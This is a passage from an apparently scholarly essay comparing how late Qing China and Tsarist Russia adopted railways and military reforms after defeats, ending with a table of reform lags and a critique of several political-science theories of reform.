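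The defeat of 1895 affected railway policy more than either Opium War had. Educated Chinese had regarded Japan as a pupil of Chinese civilization, so they found the defeat harder to explain away. The government could also no longer refuse foreign lenders, because it had to borrow to pay Japan what it owed under the peace treaty.

### Railways on foreign credit

Between 1895 and 1898 China took three loans of £16 million each, one from Russia and two from British and German banks, largely to pay the indemnity. Foreign governments also demanded railway rights. Russia obtained a line across Manchuria, Germany one in Shandong, and France one from Vietnam into Yunnan. A Belgian syndicate financed the trunk line from Beijing to Hankou, which the court had approved in 1889.

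Counts of track differ depending on what they include. China had between 200 and 300 miles at the end of 1894 and between 5,600 and 6,000 at the end of 1911. It therefore laid at least 17 times as much track between those dates as in the 18 years after the Wusong line opened.

Shen had feared much of this. According to Lee, the railways begun in the late 1890s had foreign engineers, foreign day-to-day management and entirely foreign capital. The Russian and French lines also served their governments' political aims. Chinese capital and expertise returned only after 1900.

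A foreign loan did not always mean foreign control, though. Li's old coal line became the Imperial Railways of North China, which borrowed £2.3 million from Britain in 1898 to finish its main line. Its builders had already learned to keep costs down when money was short, using light rails and plain stations. Rosenbaum calculates that once the main line was complete in 1903, net profits after debt payments were 10 to 20 per cent of the capital invested. The managers gradually confined the British staff to technical work, and by 1910 the railway was in practice under Chinese control. It also paid for most of a new line north-west from Beijing, which Chinese engineers designed and built.

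The Shanghai–Nanjing railway did much worse. Foreign engineers built it to Western standards, and in 1909 it owed $1,662,000 in interest but made only $581,000 in operating profit. Even so, Huenemann thinks the foreign-built lines were worth having. Wang counts Huenemann's book among apologetics for imperialism, but reports his estimate that by 1933 the lines had raised China's national income by at least 193 million yuan.

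### The reversal of 1898 and the New Policies

The same defeat led to a brief attempt at political reform. In June 1898 the Guangxu emperor, who was 26, began issuing edicts on schools, examinations, the army and the bureaucracy, which would have abolished many comfortable posts. He dismissed senior officials who obstructed him. His aunt Cixi, the empress dowager, had dominated the court for most of the period since 1861. Some of the emperor's advisers wanted to use soldiers against her and approached Yuan Shikai, who commanded a new Western-style force near Tianjin, but he did not help them. On 21 September Cixi retook power and confined the emperor. She had six reformers executed and cancelled most of the edicts.

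Cixi let the railways continue, and her government went ahead with the British loan that October. Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect explains fairly well why she treated the railways differently from the emperor's programme. A railway to Manchuria strengthened the state without obviously helping anyone to remove her, while the emperor's programme would have replaced her supporters in office with his own.

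In 1900 Cixi backed the Boxers, a popular movement against Christians and foreigners. The Boxers burned stations, destroyed bridges and carried off rails, and *Directory and Chronicle 1915* says they especially hated railways as a foreign innovation. Troops from eight powers then occupied Beijing. Cixi fled, and the powers imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels.

In January 1901, while still in flight, she called for proposals to reform the government. The New Policies that followed went further than the edicts she had cancelled. The government set up new schools and ministries, sent students to Japan, and in 1905 abolished the centuries-old examinations for selecting officials. It planned a New Army of 36 divisions with modern weapons and trained officers. Elected provincial assemblies met in 1909, and a parliament was due to follow.

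Cixi herself had crushed reform three years earlier, so the policy changed without a change of ruler, but it took a foreign army in her capital. This fits poorly with Fedyukin's expectation that reform will come from challengers at home, although one could reply that by 1901 her domestic position was also weak.

### Sichuan and the railway league

In the early 1900s landowners, merchants and degree-holders in several provinces set out to build railways without foreigners. The Sichuan company was founded in 1904 to connect Chengdu with the Yangzi port of Hankou. It hired Chinese engineers and refused foreign investment. According to Ichiko's *The Railway Protection Movement in Szechuan in 1911*, the section from Yichang to Chengdu was 500 miles long and needed about 70 million taels, but by 1911 the company had collected 16 million and completed eight miles.

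Only 2.6 million taels of this came from people who chose to buy shares. Another 9.5 million came from a compulsory levy on land, which landowners passed on to their tenants. The company lost three million when Shanghai banks failed in 1910, and its managers had put some of its money into their own ventures.

On 9 May 1911 the central government announced that it would take over the trunk railways. Sheng Xuanhuai, the minister responsible, had helped to buy the Wusong line 35 years earlier. He arranged a loan of £6 million from British, French, German and American banks. The plan was quite a sensible way to build railways, and it would also have ended the levy on land.

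The terms were much less sensible. The government offered cash or bonds for the seven million taels the Sichuan company still had, and bonds for the four million it had spent on the works. It offered nothing for the roughly four million the company had lost. Shareholders in other provinces were due to get nearly all their money back in cash. The government also hadn't consulted the provincial assembly, which Ichiko thinks angered its members more than the loan did. They knew they couldn't build the line quickly without foreign money.

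Assembly members, shareholders and students formed a railway league in June. Zheng, in *The Political Transformation of 1911*, describes branches for women, children, printers, silk workers and beggars, and a daily newsletter with a circulation of nearly 15,000. In late August shops and schools closed in Chengdu, and the league urged people to withhold taxes. Its supporters put up tablets in the streets to honour the late Guangxu emperor, who had allowed the private railway.

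On 7 September the acting governor-general, Zhao Erfeng, arrested ten of the leaders. A crowd of several thousand gathered outside his office to demand their release, and troops killed about forty people. Militias from the countryside then marched on the city, cut telegraph wires and attacked tax offices and prisons.

Ichiko and Zheng disagree about what kind of movement this was. Ichiko sees a struggle within the ruling class, in which the gentry defended their own interests and hoped to keep the monarchy. Zheng sees a broad coalition with new ideas about citizens' rights, and quotes a sedan-chair carrier who gave money and said that "coolies are citizens too". Zheng's evidence is strong for Chengdu, but Ichiko's account is more convincing for the villages. Peasants there had good reason to want the railway levy abolished, yet they joined a movement whose leaders wanted to keep the company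 that collected it. Ichiko attributes this to general anger about taxes and officials.

### The mutiny at Wuchang

The court sent the official Duanfang to Sichuan with troops from neighbouring Hubei, which left fewer soldiers at Wuchang, across the river from Hankou. Several thousand men in Hubei's New Army belonged to secret revolutionary societies. On 9 October a bomb some of them were making exploded accidentally, and police found membership lists. The soldiers expected arrest and mutinied the next day. They took the governor-general's offices and declared the province independent, and the chairman of the provincial assembly joined their government.

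Thirteen more provinces broke with the dynasty over the next six weeks or so. According to Zheng, revolutionaries in the New Army started the revolts in Hubei and the next five provinces. In five others, including Jiangsu and Guangdong, gentry and officials declared independence with little or no help from revolutionaries. Sichuan, where the unrest had begun, was one of the last to break away.

### How far the reforms brought the dynasty down

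Ten years earlier there had been no provincial assemblies and only the beginnings of a new-style national army. The New Policies created the organizations that broke away in 1911, and abolishing the examinations removed one of the main reasons for ambitious families to stay loyal. Reform also required higher taxes. Ichiko finds that in some parts of Sichuan people paid as much as 14 taels for every tael of regular land tax. The railway levy made up four or five of these, and the Boxer indemnity about two. Taxes on salt and pork also rose to pay for the assembly and a new police force, and to replace revenue from opium, which the government had banned.

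The assemblies and the army gave people the means to break with the dynasty, but not necessarily the desire to. Zheng argues that new ideas about rights, equality and popular sovereignty persuaded the elite to abandon the old order. A contemporary observer contrasted the officials who killed themselves when the Taiping took Wuchang with those who ran away in 1911. The reforms helped the new ideas spread through the new schools and the students who went to Japan. The defeats also helped them spread, by showing two generations that the dynasty could not protect the country.

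The leaders in Sichuan did not set out to overthrow the government. Pu Dianjun, the chairman of the assembly, turned down a revolutionary's invitation and said he only wanted to form a political party. The railway company's losses came to about a fiftieth of what China had agreed to pay Japan in 1895. If the court had consulted Pu and covered those losses, it might well have kept his support for some time. Instead, it took over the railways the day after appointing a cabinet under a Manchu prince, which the assemblies opposed.

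Refusing reform probably would not have saved the Qing. They had refused much of it before 1895 and lost two more wars by 1900. Without new taxes they could not have paid the indemnities, and without a modern army they would have had little defense against the foreign powers or a rebellion. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adopting the technology erodes the ruler's advantage. In China the defeats had already eroded much of that advantage before the main reforms began, and no one can say precisely how much of the rest the reforms took away.

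The reformed army was also good enough to defeat the rebels. The court sent its northern divisions south on the Beijing–Hankou railway, and in November they recaptured Hankou and Hanyang, across the river from the rebels at Wuchang. Many of their officers owed their careers to Yuan Shikai, who had built up these divisions after 1901. The prince regent had dismissed Yuan in 1909 and now had to call him back, because the officers would not fight hard for anyone else. Yuan stopped the advance and negotiated with the revolutionaries. On 12 February 1912 the court announced the abdication of the six-year-old emperor, and Yuan became president of the republic.

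## Tsarist Russia: railways, serfdom and the Crimean War

While Chinese officials objected mainly to railways in foreign hands, Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, is reputed to have feared what his own subjects would do with them. Acemoglu and Robinson write that his government expected factories to bring discontented workers together in the cities, and railways to let them move around the country. They add that Russia built only one line during his reign, and that defeat in the Crimean War led the government to reverse its policy.

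Russia opened three railway lines under Nicholas, who pushed the largest through against the advice of most of his ministers. He feared revolution, but a shortage of money and the government's other spending priorities did more to hold railways back. The defeat changed policy, although most of the new track came more than ten years after the peace.

### What Nicholas built

Russia's first public railway opened in 1837 and linked St Petersburg with the palace towns of Tsarskoe Selo and Pavlovsk, 27 kilometres away. Franz Anton von Gerstner, an Austrian engineer, built it with private capital. The second, finished in 1848, ran about 310 kilometres from Warsaw, then under Russian rule, to the Austrian border. The third joined St Petersburg to Moscow, about 650 kilometres away. Nicholas ordered it early in 1842, and it opened in November 1851. A line from St Petersburg to Warsaw was still unfinished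 when Nicholas died.

Russia had 1,004 kilometres of railway track in 1855, which was very little for a country of its size. France had 4,536 kilometres, Germany 7,540 and Britain 12,914 (Nefedov 2022, *Economic Policy and Railway Construction under Alexander II*).

Khusainov (2018), in *Formation and development of railways in Russia in the XIX century*, blames fear for the slow start. Officials first discussed railways in 1826, then turned down proposals for years. Count Toll, who ran the transport department, called railways the "most democratic institution" anyone could devise for transforming a state. The finance minister, Count Kankrin, complained that lord and peasant would sit side by side. Khusainov takes both remarks from much later histories, so their wording may have changed.

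In 1835 Gerstner made the risk of revolution an argument for railways instead of against them. He told Nicholas that during disorders in Ireland the British government had moved troops from Manchester to Liverpool by rail in two hours, on their way to Dublin. Nicholas then recommended railways to a committee of senior officials, mainly for moving troops at short notice, and the committee agreed unanimously that railways were useful. Khusainov thinks these officials just repeated whatever the tsar believed. That may be true of 1835, but in 1842 Kankrin and most of the other advisers opposed the Moscow line, and Nicholas overruled them.

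Richard Mowbray Haywood, the leading specialist on these railways, argued that Nicholas led the effort to modernize. Haywood's son summarizes the argument in a 2025 Worthy House review of his father's 1998 book, *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855*. Nicholas wanted a richer and stronger country without large social changes, and he thought railways would help. But in February 1842 he told his ministers he was equally sure that the Moscow line was needed and that railways elsewhere in Russia were unnecessary for the present.

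The government handled its fear of revolution mostly by policing the railways. The head of the political police had to approve every foreign engineer Gerstner hired, and Nicholas barred French engineers because he had not forgiven France for its revolution of 1830. *The "Ruler Legend"* (Haywood, 1978) describes how a minister, Perovskii, worried about supervising so many passengers and wanted the Moscow line to pass through Novgorod, where he could base his police. Nicholas chose the direct route anyway. Troops could then travel between the two capitals in 48 to 62 hours instead of more than four weeks. Weapons and Warfare reports that Nicholas had already used a railway against revolutionaries, sending 30,000 soldiers along the Warsaw line to help Austria crush the Hungarian revolt of 1848–49.

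Fear probably had more effect on factories. Khusainov notes that opening a new one required permission from a governor-general and sometimes from the tsar. But the government did not object to every factory, since it persuaded an American partnership to set up a locomotive works at Alexandrovsk.

### Fear, cost or serfdom?

The Moscow railway cost about 90 million roubles, which made it the most expensive construction project in Russia since Peter the Great founded St Petersburg. Bad harvests and epidemics made money short from 1846, and the revolutions of 1848 pushed up military spending. The line opened three years late and for many years barely covered its running costs and debt payments.

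There were also reasonable arguments against building the railway. Westwood, reviewing Haywood's earlier book *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia* (1969), points out that Russia had a difficult climate, little private capital and a canal system that other countries envied. The canal argument is weaker than it sounds, because the northern rivers froze for about half the year. Kankrin also thought the money would do more good in agriculture.

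Nefedov disputes that Russia lacked capital. Savers put their money in state banks, which paid a guaranteed 4 per cent and lent most of it to the government and to landowners. Mikhail Reutern, a later finance minister, estimated in 1866 that since 1831 the government had spent almost 1,600 million roubles more than its revenue and landowners had borrowed at least 400 million. The Moscow railway cost less than a twentieth of those two sums combined. Reutern's figures include the Crimean War and the ten years after Nicholas's death, so they overstate what Nicholas could have spent on track. But they suggest that he could have afforded a second long line if he had wanted one as much as he wanted a large army.

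The rejected private offers are harder to explain by cost. A provincial nobleman proposed a railway from Moscow to the Black Sea, but Count Kleinmichel, who ran transport from 1842, refused it. Another company wanted to build from Kharkov (now Kharkiv, in Ukraine) to the Crimean port of Feodosia. It made Kleinmichel its chief founder to win his support, but even he failed to get permission. In late 1852 French bankers offered to build from Moscow to Odessa, also without success.

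Fear of revolution could explain these refusals, but so could two financial worries. In *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia*, a student paper based largely on Haywood's earlier book, Fink (1991) quotes a rule Nicholas laid down in 1835 that the state should permit no railway unless it was sure in advance that the line would be profitable and would not ruin the shareholders. Nefedov adds that the government borrowed from the state banks and did not want savers to move their deposits into company shares. Its reliance on cheap loans from those savings would have been a reason to discourage private railways even without any fear of revolution.

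Under serfdom, peasants belonged to a landowner's estate and could not leave it without his permission. This did not prevent railway construction, and serfs were among the tens of thousands of labourers who dug the Moscow line each summer with shovels and wheelbarrows. The harm from serfdom was less direct, because landowners absorbed so much of the available credit.

Cost is the best of the three explanations, if it includes the government's decision to put the army and the landowners first. Fear may have delayed the first line by several years, but it can't explain why Nicholas then built the one railway that would bring crowds of passengers into both capitals. In the blocking model's terms, he restricted railways more than he blocked them.

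### Sevastopol

Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1853, and Britain and France joined the Ottoman side the next year. In September 1854 the allies landed in the Crimea and besieged Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base on the Black Sea. They supplied their armies by ship. Russia had no railway south of Moscow, so food and ammunition for the defenders came by cart.

*The Russian Army on the Eve of the Crimean War* (Ilyichev, 2023) reports that the small food depots in the Crimea were empty by the end of September 1854. The roads then broke down. One veteran recalled that after the battle of Inkerman in November, the army in the Crimea could not put 30,000 men into action. A railway would not have solved every supply problem. Bandages from all over Russia filled the storerooms of the post office at Simferopol, about 60 kilometres from Sevastopol, while soldiers at the front had none. Some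 officers in charge of supply wagons made 1,000 to 2,000 roubles a month by theft.

In early 1855 the British built a railway from their harbour at Balaklava to the siege lines outside Sevastopol. RailStaff's *History of Russian Railways Part 1* (2015) puts its traffic at 240 tonnes a day, enough to support a ten-day bombardment of 47,000 shells that April. The British later showed the line to Russian officers, who had no doubt that it was why they had lost the city. The officers may have overestimated its effect, since Sevastopol held out for five months after that bombardment.

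Older accounts emphasize that most Russian infantrymen carried smoothbore muskets, while many of their opponents had rifles. Ilyichev thinks the gap is exaggerated, because only 75 per cent of the British army had the new Minié rifle at the start of the campaign, and among the French only the guards and the Zouaves, an elite light infantry, had it. But three-quarters is a large share, and the Japanese shooting test showed how much better Minié rifles were at long range.

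Ilyichev is more convincing about Russian recruitment. The army took peasants and townsmen for 20 to 25 years, while nobles, merchants and clergy were exempt. Serfs became free by serving, so landowners permanently lost every serf the army took, and they resisted larger drafts. Russia could field almost a million men but had few trained men to call up after that. It had 212,000 reservists on paper, but most were unfit because soldiers left active service after 13 to 15 years at the earliest, compared with eight in Prussia. The government had to fill the gaps with raw recruits.

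### The railway programme after 1856

Nicholas died in March 1855. His son Alexander II made peace a year later, on terms that barred Russia from keeping a war fleet in the Black Sea. Over the following winter the government gave a concession to the Main Company of Russian Railways, in which French bankers had the leading role. The company was to finish the line to Warsaw and build others, including one from Moscow to Feodosia. To attract investors, the state guaranteed a return of 5 per cent according to Khusainov, or 4 per cent according to RailStaff.

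Military need was only one reason for the programme. Landowners in the south wanted railways to carry their grain to the ports. Nefedov also argues that Napoleon III of France, who had treated Russia more gently than his allies did at the peace talks, expected a favour for the bankers in return. France also pressed Alexander to lower duties on imported iron, which he did in 1857. The company then ordered 9.9 million poods (about 160,000 tonnes) of rails from England, nearly as much iron as all of Russia produced in a year.

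The programme went badly at first. The Main Company could not sell enough shares in western Europe, and attempts to sell them in Russia weakened the rouble. Nefedov estimates that these failures delayed the lines to the ports by ten years. Railway construction boomed only in the late 1860s, according to Khusainov's figures for new track.

| Period | New track (km) | Average per year (km) |
|---|---|---|
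| 1838–1867 | 5,009 | about 170 |
| 1868–1877 | 16,097 | 1,610 |
| 1878–1887 | 7,167 | 717 |
| 1888–1897 | 12,826 | 1,283 |
| 1898–1907 | 21,005 | 2,101 |

Private companies built most of the track laid in the boom years, and the state covered their losses. This gave them good reason to court the imperial family. In 1871 the tsar told a deputy minister, Andrei Delvig, which contractors should get which lines, including the one to Sevastopol. Delvig wrote that until then he had believed at least one person in Russia could not be a bribe-taker. Trains reached Sevastopol in 1875, 19 years after the Crimean War ended.

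### Did the army need emancipation?

In 1861 Alexander freed the serfs. Lumen Learning's *The 1861 Emancipation of the Serfs* gives their number as more than 23 million. Macmillan's *Reform in Russia* gives almost 50 million, which probably includes peasants on state land, whose position was different.

The historian Alfred Rieber argued in 1966 that the needs of the army drove this decision. Russia could not afford to keep a million soldiers in peacetime. It needed a smaller army and a large reserve of trained men, as Prussia had, and that meant short service. If nobody dies, an army of 600,000 has to recruit 30,000 men a year when each serves 20 years, and 100,000 when each serves six. Under the old rule all these men would leave the army free, so landowners would lose more than three times as many serfs. The villages would also fill with young men who could use a gun, living among people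 who were still serfs. Harihareswara (2001), in notes on lectures by the historian Reginald Zelnik, reports that a minister named Miliutin put the military case to Alexander. This was Dmitrii Miliutin, a general who later became war minister.

The timing fits this theory only loosely. Brooks (1984), in *Reform in the Russian Army, 1856–1861*, notes that Miliutin became war minister only in November 1861, months after emancipation, and that historians had seen little military reform in the years before. If the tsar freed the serfs for the army's sake, he might have been expected to start reforming the army sooner. Rieber's defenders can reply that he had to free the serfs first. Brooks also mentions that from 1834 most soldiers with 15 years' service could go on indefinite leave, subject to recall in wartime, so serfdom did allow a kind of reserve, made up of older soldiers.

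Alexander gave a different reason in public. In 1856 he told the Moscow nobility that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end itself from below. Under Nicholas, fear of revolt had discouraged reform. In 1842 Nicholas called serfdom an evil but said that touching it would be worse. The war seems to have made keeping serfdom look more dangerous than ending it. It set off new peasant disturbances and damaged the reputation of the army that would have to suppress them.

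The people who wrote the law also had wider aims than creating a military reserve. In *The Emancipation Reform of 1861*, Dolbilov says the drafting commissions were led by one career military administrator, Iakov Rostovtsev, and several civil officials, including Dmitrii Miliutin's brother Nikolai. They spent much of their effort on how much land the peasants would get and what they would pay for it, which mattered far more to landowners and the treasury than to recruiting officers.

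Zelnik warned his students against treating the need for an army reserve as the whole explanation for emancipation, and that seems right. The military argument helps explain why a tsar who depended on his army stopped putting emancipation off, but it explains much less about the settlement he chose.

### Universal service in 1874

The law that created a proper reserve came 13 years after emancipation. From January 1874 young men of every class were liable for service, and conscripts were chosen by lot. The normal term was six years with the army and nine in the reserve. Men who had finished primary school served only four years with the army, and university graduates six months.

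In 1870–71 Prussia and its German allies, with short-service conscripts and large reserves, beat France in a few months. This gave Russia a more recent example than its own defeat in the Crimean War, and it helped Miliutin overcome the nobles who did not want their sons to serve beside peasants. Anderson (2010), in *The Administrative and Social Reforms of Russia's Military, 1861-1874*, argues that Miliutin meant his reforms to challenge the privileges of the elite as well as to improve the army.

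Russia emancipated its serfs five years after the peace of 1856 and introduced universal military service 18 years after it. Universal service might well have taken longer if Prussia had lost the Franco-Prussian War.

### What the tsars kept

Alexander II gave up a good deal of control. *Great Reforms (Russia)*, an encyclopedia article, lists independent courts, self-governing local councils, lighter censorship and more autonomy for universities alongside the emancipation of the serfs. But he kept the power to make laws and still chose each minister himself. In March 1881 he approved a modest plan to let elected delegates advise on legislation. Revolutionaries killed him the same day, and his son Alexander III dropped the plan.

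The tsars also kept command of the armed forces. When Japan attacked in February 1904, Nicholas II divided authority in the Far East between Admiral Evgenii Alekseev and General Aleksei Kuropatkin, who disagreed about strategy. He did not decide in Kuropatkin's favour until October. Port Arthur, Russia's naval base in Manchuria, surrendered in January 1905. In May the Japanese destroyed most of the fleet that Nicholas had sent from the Baltic to relieve the base.

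Trouble at home began before the war. Acemoglu and Robinson trace the revolution of 1905 to industrialization, which had created a class of factory workers and led to a wave of strikes in 1902–03. But the war made the government look incompetent and kept much of the army thousands of kilometres away. Three weeks after Port Arthur fell, troops in St Petersburg fired on a crowd of workers bringing a petition to the tsar, and strikes and mutinies followed for most of the year.

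In October 1905 railway workers began a strike that stopped most of the network and grew into a general strike, which partly bore out Toll and Kankrin's warnings about railways some seventy years earlier. Nicholas II considered a military dictatorship but gave way on 30 October. He promised civil liberties and an elected parliament, the Duma, and said no law could take effect without its consent. Gerstner was also proved right that December, during an armed rising in Moscow. The line from St Petersburg kept running, and the government used it to bring in the guards regiment that crushed the rebels.

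Once the danger had eased, Nicholas took back part of what he had promised. The Fundamental Laws of 1906 still called him an autocrat. He could veto laws, dissolve the Duma and issue decrees when it was not sitting, and ministers answered to him. He dissolved the first Duma after ten weeks and the second after less than four months, then changed the electoral law to favour landowners. The Fundamental Laws also reserved foreign policy and command of the army and navy to the tsar. In 1915, after a run of defeats by Germany, Nicholas took command of the army in person, although most of his ministers begged him not to.

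## Comparative and statistical studies of reform after defeat

The histories of the four empires give dates for defeats and reforms, from which an average lag could be calculated. To show how the choice of dates affects the lag, the table gives six lags in years, each measured between a conventional pair of dates, along with two recalculations of each, the first from a different starting event and the second to a different step in the reform.

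| Reform | Usual dates | Lag | From another event | To another step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman drilled infantry | 1774 to 1826 | 52 | 34 (peace of 1792) | about 18 (Selim III's New Order) |
| Qing arsenals | 1842 to 1865 | 23 | 5 (fall of Beijing, 1860) | 24 (Fuzhou shipyard, 1866) |
| Qing railways | 1842 to 1889 | 47 | 29 (fall of Beijing, 1860) | 53 (foreign-financed lines after 1895) |
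| Japanese conscription | 1853 to 1873 | 20 | 10 (Kagoshima, 1863) | 9 (shogunate's army reform, 1862) |
| Russian railway programme | 1856 to 1857 | 1 | 3 (landing in the Crimea, 1854) | 12 (start of the building boom, 1868) |
| Russian universal service | 1856 to 1874 | 18 | 3 (French defeat, 1871) | 5 (emancipation of the serfs, 1861) |

The median of the usual lags is 21.5 years. Changing only the starting event cuts it to 7.5.

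Historians have a reason to measure the lag from the last defeat before a reform, because that defeat looks like the reform's cause. But by this measure, a country that lost a war every ten years could never show a lag of more than ten years, however stubborn its rulers were. Measuring from the first defeat can overstate the delay, because it assumes that rulers should have seen at once how serious their position was.

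The choice of step matters just as much. Selim III had a drilled army about 18 years after the defeat of 1774, but his own soldiers forced him to disband it in 1807, so it seems odd to count the reform. The Russian figure of one year is the most misleading in the table. Russia already had about 1,000 kilometres of railway by the end of the Crimean War, so the figure measures how quickly the government changed its policy, not how long it had refused the technology.

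The table leaves out two famous cases, Ottoman printing and Japanese guns. *Ottoman Governance and Development*, an essay on the legacy of Ottoman rule in Europe, attributes the empire's low literacy to the late arrival of the printing press, but no ban is documented, so there is no clear refusal to measure. The Japanese never gave up guns, so they could not readopt them.

The order of the lags is more reliable than their length. Whichever of these dates we use, the Qing adopted arsenals well before railways, and Japan took less time after its first shock to raise conscripts than the Ottomans took after theirs to build a drilled army that lasted. A good explanation should account for the differences between countries and between technologies in the same country.

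### Long dominance and old practices

Haym and Motin attribute the gap between China and Japan to "embeddedness", their term for the hold that old practices gain in a long-dominant state. Fast reform requires leaders who accept that they need foreign methods and officials willing to put those methods into practice. If either is missing, Haym and Motin expect weak reforms, no reforms or the collapse of the state.

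They compare this with two simpler explanations. If resources determined the outcome, China should have done better than Japan, because it had more people, wealth and soldiers. If exposure to invasion determined it, China should have moved first, because it had long land borders with European empires while Japan was protected by the sea. Only embeddedness predicts that Japan would be faster.

Some of Haym and Motin's best evidence concerns taxes. The official Huang Zunxian thought China could increase its revenue five or six times over, enough to pay for modern weapons, steamboats and railways. Most influential officials resisted tax reform until the end of the century. When the government did raise taxes after the Taiping Rebellion, provincial administrators offset the increases with informal reductions. But Haym and Motin also report that the court feared higher land taxes would cause revolts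 and make local officials more powerful. That seems more like a ruler's ordinary fear of losing control than attachment to old ways.

Researchers can measure the length of a country's dominance without knowing whether it reformed, which is an advantage of this theory. But Haym and Motin tested it on only two countries, and they chose ones whose outcomes were already well known. They also treat resistance from leaders and elites as a sign of embeddedness, which comes close to using slow reform as evidence for its own cause.

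The theory also doesn't easily explain why a state adopts some technologies sooner than others. The Qing built arsenals five years after the fall of Beijing but resisted railways for another 24 years, though their history of dominance was the same in both cases. Haym and Motin point out that the early military programme left the army's organization mostly unchanged, so perhaps only some practices were embedded, but a researcher would need to say in advance which ones.

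They suggest that the argument also fits the Ottomans. In their account, defeat in 1828–29 shook Ottoman leaders, who began extensive reforms in 1839. This leaves out the destruction of the Janissaries in 1826, which was probably the empire's most drastic military reform and came before the defeat.

### Threats from one side or two

Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia’s little divergence*, start their explanation of the same contrast from the size of the two countries and the directions from which enemies could attack. They do not assume that Chinese leaders were more complacent than Japanese ones.

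In their model, a country is a line of length χ with taxpayers spread evenly along it. A foreign threat strikes at one or both ends and weakens as it moves inland. The government builds its strength at a base, and this strength also fades with distance from the base. If too long a stretch is unprotected, the people there revolt.

Suppose the threats at the two ends average T. A single government defending both ends needs strength at its base of

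M = T + βχ/2 − (α+β)δ.

Here β is how fast its strength fades with distance, α is how fast the threats fade, and δ is the longest stretch it can leave unprotected. If two governments divide the country, each faces only the threat at its own end and needs strength equal to that threat minus αδ. Because the cost of strength rises with the square of that strength, a small country can afford the term βχ/2, but it is ruinous for a large one.

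Koyama and colleagues illustrate this with α = 4, β = 8 and δ = 0.4. Each unit of territory yields 10 in tax, and each government pays a fixed cost of 10 plus a tenth of the square of its strength. "Japan" is 2 units long and "China" is 18. The table uses these numbers to show the revenue left after defence in three situations.

| Country and threats at its two ends | One government | Two governments combined |
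|---|---|---|
| Japan, 5 and 5 | 3.3 | −2.3 |
| China, 20 and 0 | 136 | 126 |
| China, 20 and 10 | −506 | 119 |

Japan has to unify once foreign powers threaten it. China does slightly better with one government when the only threat comes from the northern steppe. When a second threat arrives by sea, a single government can no longer pay to defend both frontiers, and China has to give power to its provinces.

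The model then adds reform and assumes that a government can force through unpopular changes only if its strength reaches everywhere in its territory. A united Japan's defence spending already gives it that reach, so any reform that raises income is worthwhile. In a divided China, each government is strong near its own frontier but weak in the interior, so it would have to pay for more officials and soldiers before it could reform anything there. With the numbers above, the expense is worthwhile if reform triples income but not if it raises income by half. Officials who disagreed about the likely gains would therefore disagree about reform, as Qing officials did.

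The historical record supports parts of this. In 1858, while fighting Britain and France, the Qing gave up territory north of the Amur River to avoid a war with Russia as well. In 1874 senior Qing statesmen argued over whether to prioritize the land frontier or the coast. Provinces kept much of a new tax on goods in transit and sent Beijing an agreed sum each year. In Japan, by contrast, prefectures had to hand their surpluses to the finance ministry from 1876.

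However, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge, China's provinces gained their armies and taxes largely because the court needed help against the Taiping rebels. The main push towards decentralization therefore came from inside the country, not from a second foreign threat. Koyama and colleagues also chose the numbers in their example so that revenues would come out near zero within the range of threats they considered. The example shows how the mechanism could work, but not how large the effect was.

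The model also holds β fixed, although railways and telegraphs lower it. If β for China fell from 8 to 2, a single government facing threats of 20 and 10 would have a surplus of 76 instead of a deficit of 506. By this reasoning, a large empire had more to gain from railways than a small one, which makes the Qing delay harder to understand.

Both theories predict a slow China and a fast Japan, so we can't use these two countries to decide which is right. Russia is a difficult case for both. It was larger than China, had enemies on several sides and had been a great power for over a century. Yet it introduced universal military service 18 years after its defeat in the Crimea, about as quickly as Japan, which took 20 years from Perry's arrival. Koyama and colleagues count Russia among the large states that struggled to reform and then collapsed. Russia did collapse in 1917, but their account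 doesn't explain its fairly quick reforms after 1856.

### Rivals at home

Fedyukin expects reform when challengers upset the domestic balance of power. Among the six reforms in the table of lags, only Japanese conscription clearly came from people who had just overthrown the previous government. Alexander II inherited his throne in the normal way, and Mahmud II had weakened most of his rivals before he acted.

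The Qing arsenals are a less clear case. The provincial commanders who founded them had acquired their own armies and revenue during the Taiping war. They stayed loyal to the dynasty, but the balance of power had shifted in their favour, so Fedyukin could reasonably count the arsenals as support for his view. But the theory fits cases like this too easily. Most governments that have recently fought a serious war have had some disturbance at home, so a historian who knows that a reform happened can nearly always find a disturbance to explain it. A fair test would have to measure the disturbance before looking at whether reform followed, and include governments that went through one without reforming.

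Avant (2000), in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, uses both defeat and domestic politics to explain why France, Prussia and Britain replaced the foreign mercenaries in their armies with their own citizens. Avant argues that defeat discredits accepted ideas and loosens existing coalitions. A reform then passes more easily if the ruling coalition is split or if its members don't expect to lose much from it.

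Avant also shows that defeat doesn't determine which reforms a government adopts. Prussia lost to Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806 and later became the model of the citizen army. But at Auerstedt the Prussians had about 48,000 men against 26,000 French, so they hardly lost for lack of numbers. They had a poor commander, princes who insisted on separate commands and a king who refused to use spies. Prussia could sensibly have responded with better generals and a smaller professional army, and conservative officers argued for something like this. Reformers with Enlightenment ideas about citizenship wanted a citizen army instead and used the defeat to get it.

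Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870 made its army the obvious one to copy. Reformers elsewhere could point to its success, roughly as they did in Russia after 1871. Russia could hardly have copied this model in 1856, before those victories, so the lag between defeat and reform may depend partly on when an agreed model becomes available.

Avant's evidence comes from three European countries, and a split coalition is easier to recognize after it has allowed a reform. Still, the idea that reform needs both a shock and weak opposition fits the Ottoman record better than either condition alone. Selim III tried to reform after a shock, but the opposition was strong and the Janissaries defeated him.

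### Money and reorganization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to reorganize to use it. The same state might therefore adopt one innovation quickly and another slowly. An innovation costs less if civilian industry already makes something similar. Reorganization is harder for an old organization with a narrow idea of its job than for a young one used to experimenting. A state that can't meet these demands may look for an ally or another way to counter the new weapon.

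Horowitz tests the theory on modern battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers require a lot of money and reorganization, and very few navies have operated them well. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it thinks about its own members. Younger groups adopted it more readily than older ones with established methods.

This fits the nineteenth-century lags rather well. An arsenal cost a moderate sum and let the Qing keep their existing army. European drill was not especially expensive for the Ottomans, but it threatened the Janissaries' whole way of life, and the Ottomans took 52 years to get an army that lasted. Railways required enormous sums, which helps explain both China's delay and Russia's slow building after 1857.

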